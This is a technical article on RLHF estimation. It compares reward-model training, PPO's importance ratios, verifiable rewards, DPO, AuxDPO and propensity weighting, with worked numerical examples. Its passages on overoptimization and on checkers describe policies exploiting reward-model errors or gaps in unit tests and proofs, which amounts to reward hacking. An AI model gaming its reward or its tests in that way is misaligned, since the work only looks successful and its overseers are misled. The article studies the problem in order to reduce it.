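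This substitution makes no difference if the policy can put all its probability on one response per prompt, because the response with the highest reward also has the highest chance of winning. It can matter when the policy can't do this. For example, if the opponent's reward is always 0, a policy that always gets a reward of 1 wins 73% of its contests. A policy that gets 4 half of the time and −1 the other half has a higher average reward, 1.5, but wins only 63%.

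The KL penalty creates the same kind of difference. With $\beta = 1$, raising a response's predicted reward from 4 to 8 multiplies its probability relative to the other responses by about 55 if the objective is reward. If the objective is the chance of beating an opponent with reward 0, that chance rises from 98.2% to nearly 100%, and the response's relative probability rises by less than 2%. A reward model that badly overrates a response therefore does more damage when training maximizes reward than when it maximizes the chance of winning.

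Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined for each prompt, but this constant does not change the optimal policy. It can add noise to training, though common algorithms remove it. One variant that Lambert describes draws several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each score the average of the others, which cancels the constant exactly.

### Optimizing against an estimated reward

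The most serious difference is between evaluating a policy and searching for one. Write $r^*$ for the true reward and $\Delta = r_\phi - r^*$ for the model's error, with the arbitrary constants matched. The objective then splits into

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta].$$

The last term is the direct method's bias. If the policy is fixed in advance, the errors from overrated and underrated responses may cancel. An optimizer raises the whole sum, which it can do by finding either better responses or overrated ones.

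Suppose that 1,000 responses to a prompt all have a true reward of 0, and that the reward model's errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A policy that picks a response at random has a predicted reward close to 0, which is correct. A policy that draws 10 responses and keeps the one with the highest score has an expected predicted reward of about 1.5. This rises to about 2.5 with 100 draws and 3.2 with all 1,000. The true reward is still 0, so the reward model that evaluated the random policy correctly overestimates the reward of these policies.

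In this example the search neither helps nor harms, but it does harm when the overrated responses are worse than average. Liu and colleagues mention repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers that get high scores from reward models but that people rate poorly. They also warn that drawing more candidates and keeping the top-scoring one (best-of-N sampling) can make the problem worse.

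Researchers usually measure this effect with a "gold" reward model, a large model that replaces the human labeler. It labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and the gold model then scores the final policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in 2023 and observed a pattern known as overoptimization. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

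In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) attribute overoptimization to the responses the reward model was trained on. With unlimited labels, the reward model converges to the network's best approximation of human judgment on the old policy's responses. If the network cannot represent human judgment exactly, the best approximation on the new policy's responses generally differs. The procedure can therefore miss the optimal policy even with unlimited labels and reinforcement learning. Dudík and colleagues gave the same explanation for the direct method's bias.

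The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose is to use importance weights inside the reward model's loss. After a period of training, they refit the reward model on the same labelled pairs and give each pair the weight

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)},$$

so that pairs typical of the current policy count for more. The refitted model is still a reward model, and the method is still a direct method, but its errors should be smaller where the policy now is. The price is variance, since their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight.

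On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, the gold model rated ordinary PPO's summaries better than the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, which rose to 73.6% with two refits of the reward model. The weights may account for little of this gain, because Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001 to control variance, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. They also update the KL penalty's reference policy at each refit. In a separate single run, updating the reference policy without refitting the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%.

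### The probability ratio in PPO

The ratio in PPO is an importance weight, but it corrects for a different mismatch than propensity weighting does. Using PPO therefore doesn't mean that reward-model training already includes propensity weighting.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO. In the original algorithm, each round samples a batch from the current policy, then makes several passes of gradient steps over it. After the first step the policy has changed, so the batch comes from a slightly outdated policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each sample's advantage, which measures how much better it did than expected, by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. For language models, implementations usually compute this ratio token by token.

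PPO also clips the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to push a probability further than that in one round. On seven simulated robot tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task.

For whole responses and without clipping, the correction amounts to

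$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big].$$

The left side has the form of IPS, but it weights the reward model's scores instead of the logged outcomes. The right side is the direct method's objective, including the bias $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\Delta]$, which even a perfect correction would not remove. If GPT-4 wrote the labelled responses, the ratio does not include GPT-4's probabilities.

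The ratio has to correct for more in current systems, because sampling and training often run at the same time on separate machines. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a system in which one training batch can mix responses from several earlier snapshots of the policy. The system stores each token's probability when the token is sampled and uses that as the denominator. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) describes another source of mismatch, which is numerical. The software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities from identical weights.

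Their experiments show that the ratio matters when the sampler's weights are out of date. They trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle while the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 steps. Test accuracy was 0.2% without correction, 20.9% with importance weights, and 46.5% when the sampler stayed up to date. A fixed rule decides which answers to the puzzle are right, so the training had no human-labelled responses to correct for, but it still needed the ratio.

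### More samples and more labels

Drawing more responses from the policy reduces the random error in the average score but not the reward model's bias, because scoring more text with the same reward model adds no information about what people prefer. If the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average is 0.2 with 100 responses and 0.02 with 10,000. If the reward model overrates the policy's responses by 0.5 on average, both averages are 0.5 too high in expectation.

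More labels do supply such information, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward any method can gain from $M$ comparisons if the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point:

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula assumes that the true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of the relevant ones is only about $s\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(2pM)$, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization.

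To test the dependence on $M$, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N sampling reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Over this range, a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by about 40%. The number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

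Which responses people label also matters. New comparisons between the current policy's own responses reduce the mismatch that Ackermann and colleagues describe, whereas more comparisons between old responses may not. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on updated human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less than the one before. Without new labels, one can make the optimizer more cautious by averaging several reward models or by subtracting a penalty from the score where the reward model is uncertain, as Liu and colleagues describe.

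### Rewards from a checker

In mathematics and programming, a program can often compute the reward. A unit test runs the code, and a proof checker verifies each step of a proof. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses these results, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, instead of a reward model's scores.

Using a checker removes the need for an estimated reward. There is no log of human choices, so there is no logging policy whose responses could differ from the new policy's. The checker can score every new response, and the plain average of its results is an unbiased estimate of the policy's pass rate. This is ordinary on-policy evaluation, so the direct method's bias does not arise.

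The KL penalty is also less necessary when there is no reward model. Lambert observes that many systems that train reasoning with verifiable rewards have dropped it.

Sampling then becomes the main difficulty. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, and when every attempt fails, the scores don't show which was closest. More sampling helps because each new attempt gets a correct score.

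The score is correct only about what the checker tests. Code can pass every unit test and still fail on an input the tests omit, and a valid formal proof can prove a statement that does not express the intended theorem. An optimizer can exploit these gaps much as it exploits a reward model's errors, although the gaps come from the specification rather than estimation. Liu and colleagues regard checkers as a complement to human preferences because such rewards do not directly capture helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

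## Is DPO a propensity-weighted estimator?

One could call DPO a form of propensity weighting because it has no separate reward model and uses a probability ratio that equals the importance weight if the reference policy generated the data.

DPO also depends on overlap. Azar and colleagues give an example in which a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy, but the logging policy only generates the first two. They use the example for their own loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), but it also applies to DPO because both losses depend on the policy only through the relative probabilities of the two responses in a pair. A policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore has the same loss as one with 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91, so the data cannot rule out a policy that nearly always gives the unrated response. In reward-model training, the KL penalty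 applies to everything the new policy generates, so it discourages such a policy unless the reward model badly overrates the unseen response.

A stricter test of the analogy is to compare how the two methods change the policy.

### The effect of one pair on the policy

The IPS objective of Xu and colleagues is half the average importance weight of the winning responses. For a single pair, gradient ascent on it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

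$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

For DPO, the direction that Rafailov and colleagues derive is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. IPS raises the winner's log-probability, with a coefficient proportional to the winner's importance weight. DPO raises the winner's and lowers the loser's, with a shared coefficient that never exceeds $\beta$.

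DPO and IPS can agree at the start of training. Suppose the reference policy generated the pairs and training starts from that policy. The coefficients are then the same for every pair, 1/2 for IPS and $\beta/2$ for DPO. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own responses, so the average gradients for winners and losers are equal and opposite. DPO's expected first step therefore has the same direction as that of IPS and is $2\beta$ times as long.

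After the first step, the coefficients change in opposite directions. The table shows them for a pair whose losing response still has its original probability, with $\beta = 0.1$, one of the values Rafailov and colleagues tried.

| Winner's probability relative to the start | IPS coefficient | DPO coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.005 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.039 |

IPS has its largest coefficients on winners that the policy already favours, and these cause its variance. DPO's coefficients are largest on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, and they vary by a factor of only 1.6 over this range. One pair can still have a large effect on DPO if its log-probability gradients are large, but not because of a large importance weight.

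Rafailov and colleagues call DPO's coefficient an importance weight, which may have encouraged the analogy, but it doesn't correct for how the data arose. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$ is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the loser wins. It is a prediction error, like the residual in a logistic regression. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler loss without this factor could make the language model degenerate.

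Because DPO subtracts the loser's gradient, it can make the winner less likely. A small DPO step on one pair changes the winner's log-probability in proportion to $g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the winner's and loser's log-probabilities. This change is negative if $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which can happen when the two responses are similar. The loser's log-probability then falls even more. A small IPS step on one pair, by contrast, always makes the winner more likely. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites several earlier studies of DPO making the winner less likely.

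Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, find another asymmetry by differentiating the loss with respect to the winner's and loser's probabilities. The ratio of the winner's derivative to the loser's is $-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. If the winner has probability 0.1 and the loser 0.001, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to the loser's probability. They argue that this imbalance makes DPO fragile when the data do not come from the current policy. However, the imbalance depends on the choice of variable, because the derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities are equal in size.

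Their simulation does support the concern about data. It has 100 possible responses, with one bell-shaped curve for how likely the model is to write each response and another for how much raters like it. DPO's largest updates could fall far from the centres of both curves when the pairs were drawn equally from all responses, but its updates resembled those of a stand-in for PPO when the pairs came from the model.

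### An outcome model in the policy's own parameters

DPO has no separate outcome model because the policy itself serves as one. The policy's implicit rewards predict which response people will prefer, and training fits those predictions to the recorded choices. IPS only adds up the weights of recorded wins, without predicting the outcome of any pair.

DPO therefore needs the Bradley-Terry assumption, which IPS does not. Suppose people prefer response A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds add, so people should prefer A to C 94% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no reward function fits all three pairs, so DPO can only approximate them. IPS can still estimate how often a policy would win.

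The damage may be limited. If the policy can be any distribution and each pair consists of two independent responses from the logging policy, then at DPO's optimum every response's predicted win rate against the logging policy equals its actual win rate. The implicit rewards then rank the responses by win rate even when the Bradley-Terry model is false. The sizes of the gaps between rewards, and so the probability each response receives, still depend on that model.

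Reward-model training involves the same compromise. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and reward-model training have the same optimal policy, even if the Bradley-Terry model is false. The proof assumes that the best-fitting rewards are finite and that the reward model and the policy are both unrestricted in form. Under these assumptions, DPO is a direct method that stores its reward model in the policy.

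### Propensity or anchor

The denominator in the DPO loss looks like a propensity. Its role becomes clearer when the logging policy and the reference policy differ.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one formal and one casual, and that people prefer the formal one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the reference policy give each answer probability 0.5. With enough data, DPO makes the implicit rewards differ by 1, so the trained policy gives the formal answer 73% of the time. This is true whether the logging policy wrote the two answers equally often or wrote the formal one 90% of the time. The logging policy affects only the precision, because it determines how many pairs compare different answers. Out of 1,000 pairs, about 500 do in the first case and about 180 in the second.

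Changing the reference policy does change the result. If it gives the formal answer probability 0.9, the trained policy gives that answer 96% of the time. Both 73% and 96% are correct, because they are solutions to different problems. In general, if the policy can be any distribution and the pairs cover all the responses, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, whichever policy wrote the pairs. The reference policy is the point from which training measures how far the policy has moved.

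A propensity, by contrast, is a fact about the data, and an analyst can get it wrong. Suppose the logging policy wrote the formal answer 90% of the time, and the analyst wants to know how often a policy that chooses evenly would beat the logging policy. The true answer is 41%, and IPS with the correct propensities gives 41% on average. If the analyst believes that the logging policy also chose evenly, every importance weight is 1 and IPS incorrectly gives 50%.

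The difference also appears in how researchers replace a missing policy. Rafailov and colleagues train their substitute reference policy on the winning responses only. If the logging policy produced the two answers equally often, about 62% of the winners would be formal, so the substitute would be a biased estimate of the propensities. It is still a reasonable anchor because it favours the better answer. Xu and colleagues need the policy as a propensity, so they train their substitute on both responses in each pair.

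Xu and colleagues nevertheless claim that DPO fails when the reference policy is misspecified, by which they mean that it differs from the policy that generated the data. They bound the reward that DPO loses relative to the best policy, up to constant factors, by

$$e^{-c/\beta} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \left\|\frac{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right\|.$$

Here $c$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best and second-best response to any prompt, $v$ measures the complexity of the set of possible policies, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The last term is the average relative error of the reference policy $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ used in training, and it does not shrink as $n$ grows.

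The proof in their appendix relies on an assumption missing from the main text, that some policy in the set has an implicit reward equal to the true reward when the correct reference policy is in the denominator. With a different denominator, the same set of policies expresses different rewards, and the true reward may no longer be among them. The last term allows for this loss of fit, not for incorrect weighting of the data.

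If the set contains every policy, there is no loss of fit, because DPO can represent any reward using any reference policy that gives every response some probability. In the two-answer example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and enough data, DPO gives the better answer 99.995% of the time, even though the reference policy chooses evenly and the logging policy did not. The example shows that a fixed error in the reference policy does not always cause a permanent loss, contrary to a remark by Xu and colleagues. An upper bound cannot establish their claim, but the claim can be true of a real language model, which can represent only some policies.

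### When the policy cannot express the reward

Gopalan and colleagues analyse the case in which the true reward $r^*$ is not the implicit reward of any policy that the network can represent. They assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that data are unlimited, which rules out noise as an explanation for any failure. They prove that DPO then chooses the implicit reward

$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R_\beta}\ \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)\Big),$$

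where $\mathcal R_\beta$ is the set of implicit rewards available to the network, $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times people compared $y$ with $y'$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between two win probabilities. DPO projects the true reward onto the available ones and weights each pair by how often people compared it. If the true reward is available, every term can be zero and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the counts determine which errors DPO accepts. A reward model that is too small makes the same kind of projection onto its own set of functions, but Gopalan and colleagues assume for comparison that the reward model is accurate.

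Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $t$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^t$, $e^{-t}$ and 1. The reference policy is uniform ($t=0$), so its average reward is 2. With $\beta=1$, the differences in implicit reward are $2t$ for A minus B, $t$ for A minus C, and $-t$ for B minus C. The true differences are $-1$, $1$ and $2$. No single $t$ can match all three, since the first and third require a negative $t$ and the second a positive one.

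If people compare only A with C, DPO sets $t=1$, which fits that comparison perfectly. But raising $t$ takes probability away from B, the best response, so the average reward falls to 1.85, below its level before training. No method could learn the value of B from such data. Gopalan and colleagues therefore also use 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each remaining pair, with exact win probabilities, and the average reward still falls.

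| Training | $t$ | Probability of B | Average reward | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, only A against C | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, counts of 50, 5 and 5 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1.90 | 1.84 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.48 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| KL-penalized optimum | −1.00 | 0.67 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

The last row shows the best this one-parameter policy can do on the objective of reward-model training when the reward model is accurate. Maximizing that objective cannot lower the average reward from its starting value, because the KL penalty is zero at the start and positive everywhere else.

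One can understand DPO's results as a regression. Give A, B and C the values $s = 1$, $-1$ and $0$, the multiples of $t$ in the exponents. DPO has to approximate the rewards, up to a constant, by a multiple of $s$. When the reward differences are modest and the pairs consist of independent responses from the logging policy, the multiple is close to the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression of reward on $s$:

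$$\beta t \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(r,s)}{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(s)}.$$

If a logging policy generates A, B and C in the ratio 10 to 1 to 10, and we leave out pairs of identical responses, we would expect counts of 50, 5 and 5. For these counts, the formula gives $t \approx 0.40$. For equal counts it gives $-0.50$, close to the exact value of $-0.43$, and for comparisons of A with C alone it gives exactly 1.

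For large $\beta$, Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximation to the KL-penalized optimum. In this example, it is the same regression slope, computed over the reference policy's responses instead of the logging policy's. So the mismatch between the two policies does matter when the policy cannot express the reward. As with the direct method's bias, the cause is that the fit is best on the responses that appear often in the data.

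IPS with the correct propensities avoids this error. Against the logging policy with the 10 to 1 to 10 ratio, B wins 79% of the time, A 60% and C 37%, so the IPS gradient lowers $t$ and moves probability to B. DPO raises $t$ on the same data.

One can repair part of the problem by adding propensity weights to DPO. Multiplying each pair's loss by

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}$$

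makes the counts of 50, 5 and 5 equivalent to equal counts. The result moves from $t=0.40$ to $t=-0.43$, B becomes the most likely response, and the average reward rises to 2.17. If DPO already weighted by propensity, this correction would change nothing. It has the usual cost in variance, because the 10 comparisons that involve B now carry two thirds of the total weight. It is also impossible when people have compared only A with C, since the logging policy then gives B no probability.

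Reweighting restores the correct order but not the optimum, which is near $t=-1.0$. Some of the gap arises because $\beta=1$ lets the policy move far from the reference policy, where the large-$\beta$ approximation is poor. With $\beta=10$ the two are closer, at $-0.043$ for DPO with equal counts and $-0.053$ for the optimum. Most of the remaining difference comes from the logistic function, which flattens out for large reward differences and so gives the comparison of B with C less influence.

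Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs the reference policy to cover every response that a policy might produce. Gopalan and colleagues conclude from the example that this overlap is not sufficient, because the uniform policy provides it and DPO still fails. However, the pairs did not come from a uniform policy, which would have produced equal counts on average. The logging policy behind counts of 50, 5 and 5 gives B a probability of about 5%. This is still overlap, so the conclusion stands, but the example does not show DPO reversing the order of A and B on data from the reference policy itself.

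### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a different repair, AuxDPO, which changes the model instead of the weights. During training, it adds a free number $\delta(x,y)$, an offset, to the implicit reward of each response. The offsets let the model fit rewards that the policy alone cannot express. Without any restriction they could explain all of the preferences and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that would not alter the KL-penalized optimum if one added them to the true reward. For large $\beta$, the condition is approximately

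$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=0.$$

In the example, this means that A and B must have the same offset, $d$. C's offset can be set to zero because only differences matter. With $\beta=1$ and the linear approximation, the model must satisfy $2t=-1$ for A against B, $t+d=1$ for A against C and $-t+d=2$ for B against C. The solution $t=-0.5$, $d=1.5$ fits all three comparisons exactly. The counts no longer affect the result, as long as people have compared B with something. If they have compared only A with C, the model has one equation for two unknowns.

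In the simulations of Gopalan and colleagues, AuxDPO reached $t=-0.50$, with an average reward of 2.20, whether the counts were 50, 5 and 5 or equal. On the unequal counts, IPO and DPOP, a DPO variant that adds a penalty to keep the winner's probability high, both reached $t=0.10$, with an average reward of 1.97. AuxDPO did not reach the exact optimum of $-1.0$ because its condition on the offsets comes from the large-$\beta$ approximation and $\beta$ was only 1.

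They also trained language models of 0.6, 1 and 8 billion parameters. One test was MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. In one setting, the models trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. In the other, they trained on 80% of MMLU-Pro, with the correct option as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser, and were tested on the rest. The 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, answered the following percentages of questions correctly.

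| Method | After training on UltraFeedback | After training on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

A second measure was how often a model gave the better of two responses the higher score. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of the three models, two benchmarks (MMLU-Pro and RewardBench 2) and two kinds of training data. The largest gains came on RewardBench 2 after training on UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 8% relative to the untrained model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. For the 1-billion-parameter model, DPO raised accuracy by 14% and AuxDPO by 43%.

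These results fit the theory in one respect. AuxDPO had a clear advantage when Gopalan and colleagues trained only the last layer of a model or a small set of added parameters. A policy with fewer adjustable parameters can express fewer rewards, so DPO should have a larger misfit for AuxDPO to correct. However, the experiments do not include reward-model training, so they do not test the theory's prediction that AuxDPO comes closer than DPO to the result of that training.

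The algorithm that trained the large models also differs from the theory. In the theory, each response has one offset that many comparisons share, but in the experiments each training pair has two offsets of its own, and a penalty enforces the condition on them only approximately, batch by batch. With billions of parameters and a few responses per batch, the gradients in the condition are generally linearly independent, so the condition holds exactly only when all the offsets are zero, which would make AuxDPO the same as DPO. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this by adding a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The theory does not cover this term, so the gains on language models may come from something other than removing misspecification. AuxDPO also needs more memory. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it used about 82 gigabytes on most of the processors, compared with 29 for DPO.

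## Can propensity weights be used on long text without the variance exploding?

In the one-parameter example, propensity weights corrected DPO's ranking but increased the variance, even though the rarest response had a probability of about 5%. Language model responses often run to hundreds of tokens, so each whole response has a tiny probability and the weights vary much more.

### The average weight of the winners

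The IPS estimator of Xu and colleagues, half the average importance weight of the winning responses, rests on a short identity. Let $g(x,y,y')$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$, and let $w(x,y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$. The new policy's chance of beating the logging policy is

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_0}\big[g(x,y,y')\big]=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_0}\big[w(x,y)\,g(x,y,y')\big].$$

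The second expression samples $y$ from the logging policy and corrects for that with the weight. Both responses now come from $\pi_0$, like the two responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ in a logged pair. Let $Z$ be 1 if the labeler preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Since $Z$ averages to $g(x,Y_1,Y_2)$, it follows that $p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[w(x,Y_1)Z]$. Swapping the two responses gives $p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[w(x,Y_2)(1-Z)]$. The average of the two is

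$$p(\pi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,Y_1)Z+w(x,Y_2)(1-Z)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,y_w)\big],$$

because in any pair only the winner's term differs from zero.

The derivation assumes overlap, and that the two logged responses are independent draws from the logging policy. Likewise, the new policy's chance of losing is half the expected weight of the loser, because weights average 1 over all logged responses and so the winner's and loser's weights add up to 2 on average.

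### How the weights grow with length

The weight of a response is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the new policy makes each of 200 tokens 1.05 times as likely, for instance by raising a probability from 0.40 to 0.42, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If each ratio is 0.95 instead, the weight is about 0.00004. *EPIC* (2026) notes that for sequential decisions in general, the full product gives an unbiased correction, but its variance can rise rapidly with the number of steps.

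The KL divergence between the policies sets a lower limit on the spread of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w]\;\ge\;e^{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]}=e^{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)}.$$

The inequality is Jensen's. If the log-weight is the sum of many small, roughly independent contributions, it is approximately normal, and the mean squared weight is then $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The effective sample size is the number of logged responses divided by the mean squared weight. It is roughly the number of responses from the new policy itself that would be equally informative.

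| KL divergence per response | Mean squared weight, at least | Mean squared weight, bell curve | Effective size of 100,000 logged responses, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 13,500 |
| 3 | 20 | 400 | 250 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 | 5 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 490 million | 0.0002 |

A divergence of 5 over 200 tokens is only 0.025 per token. At that divergence, the median weight is 0.007, and half of the average weight comes from responses with weights above 148. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 logged responses have weights that high. A log of a few hundred responses will usually contain none of them, so the estimate comes out too low, and the error can't be detected from the observed weights.

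### Propensities that nobody recorded

When a streaming service makes a recommendation, it can store the probability of that recommendation. Preference datasets often lack these probabilities, and some, like PRISM, mix responses from many models.

If several models wrote the responses independently, with model $k$ writing a share $\alpha_k$, the propensity of a response is $\sum_k\alpha_k\pi_k(y\mid x)$. Computing it requires every model's probability for every logged response, including those that other models wrote. Commercial services often return text without these probabilities, which also depend on sampling settings such as temperature.

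Some datasets always pair one model with another, so the two responses are not independent draws from a single mixture, and the identity changes slightly. If the denominator of each response's weight is the probability of that response under the model that wrote it, half the expected weight of the winner is the average of the new policy's chances of beating each of the two models.

Xu and colleagues train a substitute for the logging policy. Small errors in such a substitute compound over the tokens of a response. If its probability for each token is 1% too low, the weight of a 200-token response is about 7.5 times too large.

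London and Sandler (2018), in *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, also learned an unknown logging policy from its log, with a negligible effect on their results. But they used the learned policy to regularize training, and their problems had a fixed, finite list of actions, so their weights were not products of hundreds of ratios.

### Capping the weights

The simplest way to limit the variance is to replace each weight $w$ with $\min(w,M)$ for some cap $M$. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) uses this clipping to learn policies from logs of clicks and similar feedback. If rewards are zero or positive, clipping can only lower an estimate, and the reduction is largest for policies far from the logging policy.

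In the earlier table of three responses, where response C had a weight of 16, a cap of 5 reduces the standard deviation for 1,000 answers from 0.104 to 0.033, but it also lowers the expected estimate from the correct 0.83 to 0.335. The cap therefore increases the mean squared error with 1,000 answers, and reduces it only for logs of fewer than about 40.

Capping the weights can seriously bias estimates on long text. Suppose the divergence is 5, the log-weights follow a normal distribution, and every response has a 0.5 chance of winning, whatever its weight. The new policy's true chance of winning is then 0.5, but a cap of 10 lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.30 and the estimated chance of winning to 0.15. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest setting the cap near the ratio of the largest logged propensity to the smallest, but for whole responses that ratio is so large that the cap would hardly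 ever apply.

Recommender systems also have the length problem when they optimize a whole session instead of one click. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), one ratio was not enough to correct for the old policy, and using more than ten brought no further gain. The best cap on the weights was 0.5, below the weight of 1 that an unchanged policy would have. Leaving out the weights gave the new policy a worse estimated value under importance sampling, the direct method and a doubly robust estimate.

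### Shortening the product

Several methods for language models avoid multiplying all the token ratios together. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) takes their geometric mean, so 200 ratios of 1.05 give 1.05 instead of about 17,000. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), which uses GSPO, explains that without the mean, changes in a few tokens would change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. The geometric mean makes training steadier, but weighting the old policy's responses by it no longer gives the average over the new policy's responses.

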